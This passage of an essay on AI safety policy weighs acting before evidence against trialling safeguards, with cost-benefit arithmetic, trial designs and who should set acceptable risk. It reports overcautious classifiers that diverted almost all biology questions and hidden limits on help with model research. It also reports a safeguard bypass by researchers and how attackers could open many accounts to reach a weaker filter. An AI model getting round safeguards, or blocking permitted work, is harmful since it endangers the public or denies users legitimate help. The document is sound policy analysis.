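The trial of two lengths of review would run for 20 weeks, and the company would have to review its agents' code somehow in the meantime. A developer with a dangerous model should put a safeguard in place without waiting for a trial, because an unprotected model could do irreversible harm. But that risk rarely justifies choosing a costly safeguard over a simpler one. Much of the dispute over evidence in AI policy is about whether to act at all, whereas a randomised comparison mostly helps people choose between two ways of acting.

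### The case for acting first

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof makes regulators more likely to neglect a real danger than to overreact. Researchers can't easily study some harms in a laboratory, and there are no data on harms that have never happened. Companies also hold much of the relevant information, and lawyers commonly advise them not to put known dangers in writing because the documents could make them lose a lawsuit. Companies have even more reason to avoid documenting dangers if regulators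 act only on documented ones.

A long run without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. That record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California and several of the state's members of Congress opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, partly because nobody had yet observed the harms it addressed.

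The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence and there is little evidence about many of the worst AI harms. Smokers develop lung cancer at well over ten times the rate of people who have never smoked, a difference large enough under Glasziou and colleagues' rule of thumb to blame cigarettes without a randomised trial.

Casper and colleagues have a better argument for cases like these. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register powerful models or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. This seems right for registration, which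 requires little more than paperwork. Independent audits can cost a company far more, so it is worth testing which kind works best even if the law already requires one.

Trials are also slower than releases, as Active Site's trial of novices showed. The researcher who described that trial for METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because a good classifier takes months to develop. The researcher would accept a few months of extra risk between trials only if misuse is unlikely and the company can reverse its release decision. A company can tighten the filters around a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights it has published.

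In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and weapons-related misuse, including more than 100 security controls, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The company wanted to refine these measures before they became necessary, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared.

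### What untested measures cost

Some safety measures block useful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August it introduced a narrower classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic argues that holding back the whole model for weeks or months, which was the alternative, would have been worse for everyone who wanted it for something other than biology.

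A government order can block much more. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

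The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

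Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass. The government may not have known at first how serious it was, and a temporary suspension is easier to defend than a permanent one. But officials could find out whether weaker models could do the same thing by running them on the same task, which should take days at most and doesn't require a trial. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the broader point that policymakers can use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harm.

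Safeguards also take skilled people away from other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

A measure that people wrongly believe is working can be worse than an expensive one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and many of the outside vendors that vetted these people had weak screening. Nobody noticed the problem because a software setting had switched off the logging as well as the blocking. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these,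 and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming.

Even an excellent trial of the classifiers would not have revealed this fault, because they worked when they were running. Someone could have found it by sending a forbidden request through a contractor's account. Developers need to run this kind of check, which takes almost no time or money, before they consider a trial.

Users can also help find a safeguard's mistakes by reporting them, but only if they can tell when it has weakened an answer. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its help with developing frontier language models, and at first these were not visible to users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made them visible after many researchers objected.

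Finally, people find it hard to remove a safety measure once they have adopted it. The measure seems to be working if nothing goes wrong, and if something does, the obvious remedy is more of it, as Halsted's followers concluded when cancer came back. Anyone who removes the measure also risks being blamed for the next accident.

Supporters of early action can reply that most of these drawbacks are reversible, and that Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier within two months. But that classifier frustrated users whose business the company wanted. People are less likely to press for the removal of an internal monitoring system or a compulsory audit. A measure that covers everyone also leaves no comparison group, as happened with the San Diego hospital's compulsory security course.

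### A hundred million dollars against a trillion

Suppose a procedure costs $100 million a year and might prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least

$$\frac{10^8}{10^{12}} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

No trial could detect this effect directly. If the procedure lowered the yearly probability of catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 years of observation in each group, according to the formula for rare harms, with whole societies as the units. A developer who had to prove the benefit by counting catastrophes would never adopt the procedure, however effective it was.

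But this calculation can justify almost any procedure. A hundred procedures, each supposed to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, would together lower it by one percentage point. If the total risk is 0.1% a year, at most ten of them can work as well as their supporters believe.

An effect too small to detect could also be harmful. A long pause, for example, might let a less careful competitor take the lead. If a procedure has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly probability by 2 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by 1 in 10,000, the expected reduction is 0.8 in 10,000, which no longer justifies the $100 million cost.

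The calculation also compares the procedure only with doing nothing. Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe without any safeguard is 5 in 10,000, and the procedure is a costly filter that would stop 60% of the attacks that could cause it. A simple filter costing $5 million a year would stop 50%.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Reduction in yearly probability | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
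|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | $5 million | 2.5 in 10,000 | $250 million | $245 million |
| Costly filter | $100 million | 3 in 10,000 | $300 million | $200 million |

Compared with no filter, the costly filter avoids expected losses worth three times its price. But it costs $95 million more than the simple filter and avoids only $50 million more in expected losses. If the two filters stopped the same share of attacks, the extra $95 million would be wasted every year.

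To be worth the extra money, the costly filter would have to stop a larger share of attacks than the simple one by at least the following amount, with costs in millions of dollars:

$$\frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{loss} \times \text{yearly probability}} = \frac{95}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005} = 0.19$$

That is a difference of 19 percentage points, which a trial can easily detect. Detecting even the 10-point difference in the example would take fewer than 400 test attacks on each filter. The developer can therefore learn a lot about whether the extra spending is worthwhile without observing a catastrophe, as long as the test attacks resemble real ones.

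The result still depends on a guess about the yearly probability. If that probability were ten times higher, an advantage of 1.9 points would justify the costly filter, and detecting it would take about 11,000 test attacks on each filter. If the possible loss were far greater than $1 trillion, even a tiny advantage would be enough, so someone could argue for buying the costly filter without any test. But the $95 million could also pay for other safeguards, and choosing the one that reduces the danger most becomes more important as the danger grows.

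### Equipoise

Doctors generally consider it ethical to randomise patients when there is equipoise, meaning that informed people are really uncertain which of two options is better. Many medical ethicists apply this test to the profession as a whole, because individual doctors nearly always have a preference. By that standard Fisher's trial was ethical even though some surgeons were certain it would kill women, because other well-informed surgeons were just as certain that the radical operation was unnecessary.

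A trial that gives some users a dangerous model with no safeguard would usually fail this test. Few informed people doubt that a reasonable filter is better than nothing when a model could help someone build a weapon. Comparing two safeguards is easier to justify, because everyone keeps protection that some informed people consider good enough.

A simpler measure can prove inadequate, as it did in the Cape Town mastectomy trial, which the surgeons stopped early. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what result would make them stop a trial.

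AI trials can also put people at risk who have not agreed to take part, a problem that the surgical trials mostly avoided. A woman who joined Fisher's trial had agreed to take part, and she both bore the risk of a smaller operation and stood to benefit from a less disabling one. If a company tests a cheaper filter, the company saves the money while the public bears much of the risk. It is therefore not enough for the company's own staff to be unsure which filter is better. People with no stake in the savings should also be unsure, or accept that any extra risk is small enough, and they should review the plan before the trial starts.

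### Testing without leaving anyone unprotected

A developer can often learn most of what it needs by running the cheaper measure without letting it act. With two filters, for example, the costly one continues to block content while the cheaper one only records what it would have blocked. Suppose a million conversations give the following results.

| | Simple filter would block | Simple filter would allow |
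|---|---|---|
| Costly filter blocks | 900 | 100 |
| Costly filter allows | 200 | 998,800 |

As in other paired tests, only the cases where the two filters disagree affect the comparison, so experts need to read just 300 conversations. If 12 of the 100 conversations that only the costly filter blocked were dangerous, and 3 of the 200 that only the simple filter would have blocked were dangerous, the costly filter caught nine more dangerous conversations per million, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 17.

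Silent running exposes users to no extra risk if it works as planned. It becomes unsafe if engineers accidentally disable the filter that is supposed to be blocking requests, so they should send test requests throughout the trial to check that this filter still works. Like a replay of recorded attacks, silent running can't show how attackers would adapt once the simple filter does the blocking. Some measures can't run silently. Developers can't test a pause in training without actually pausing, and a human reviewer who knows that someone else's decision will count may not try very hard.

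The next step could be a reduction trial, in which the developer keeps the costly measure for most users and gives the simpler one to a randomly chosen group. Anthropic could have done this in August by keeping the broad biology classifier on half of its accounts for another month. In its announcement, Anthropic reported how much diversions fell and said that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gave no figures for how many dangerous requests each version misses.

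Choosing accounts at random can create a weakness. If 5% of accounts have the weaker filter, an attacker who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance of getting at least one with that filter. A reduction trial is therefore safer among customers whose identity the company has checked. Such a trial would be unsafe for any measure where a single failure is irreversible. If thieves copy a model's weights while the company is testing weaker security, restoring the old controls won't get the weights back. The company could test those controls on a decoy file of the same size instead.

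When developers adopt a safety measure, they should set a date for testing it and say what result would lead them to scale it back. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, since a useful safeguard could lapse simply because nobody had tested it.

A company can also draw lots for the order in which teams receive a new measure, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's monitoring. Suppose it has 12 teams and can add three each month. The first three months then give 18 team-months with the new measure and 18 with the old one. A new model released halfway through would affect both groups, but not equally, because the share of teams with the new measure grows each month. An analyst should therefore compare teams within each month. Twelve teams is still a small number, and the chance to compare them ends when the last three join.

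The lottery causes no extra delay on average if the company could not have introduced the measure faster without it. Delaying an urgent measure to allow a comparison would be unsafe, as would making the most dangerous projects wait. Those projects should receive the measure first, outside the lottery, although the trial will then provide little evidence of how well it works for them.

### Who should set the margin?

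In all three designs, someone has to decide how much extra harm to accept in return for a cheaper safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release.

A company that makes this decision alone will tend to accept too much risk, even if it calculates honestly. In the earlier example, the costly filter needed a 19-point advantage to be worth buying. If the company would bear only $100 billion of the catastrophe's $1 trillion cost, it would need a 190-point advantage. No filter can stop more than 100% of attacks, so the company would never find the costly filter worth the extra money.

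The developer can reasonably set the margin for harms that fall mainly on itself, such as lost work after an agent deletes its files. A regulator or another body that answers to the public should set the margin for harms to outsiders. That body would still depend on companies for much of its information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. The regulator should therefore publish the margin and its reasons before the trial begins, and independent analysts should be able to examine the results.

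Regulators can also be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for a medical discovery that a filter delayed. A regulator who insists on almost no extra risk can make the necessary trial so large that no simpler safeguard could pass it. Biologists and doctors whose work the filter blocks should also have a say in how much extra risk is acceptable.
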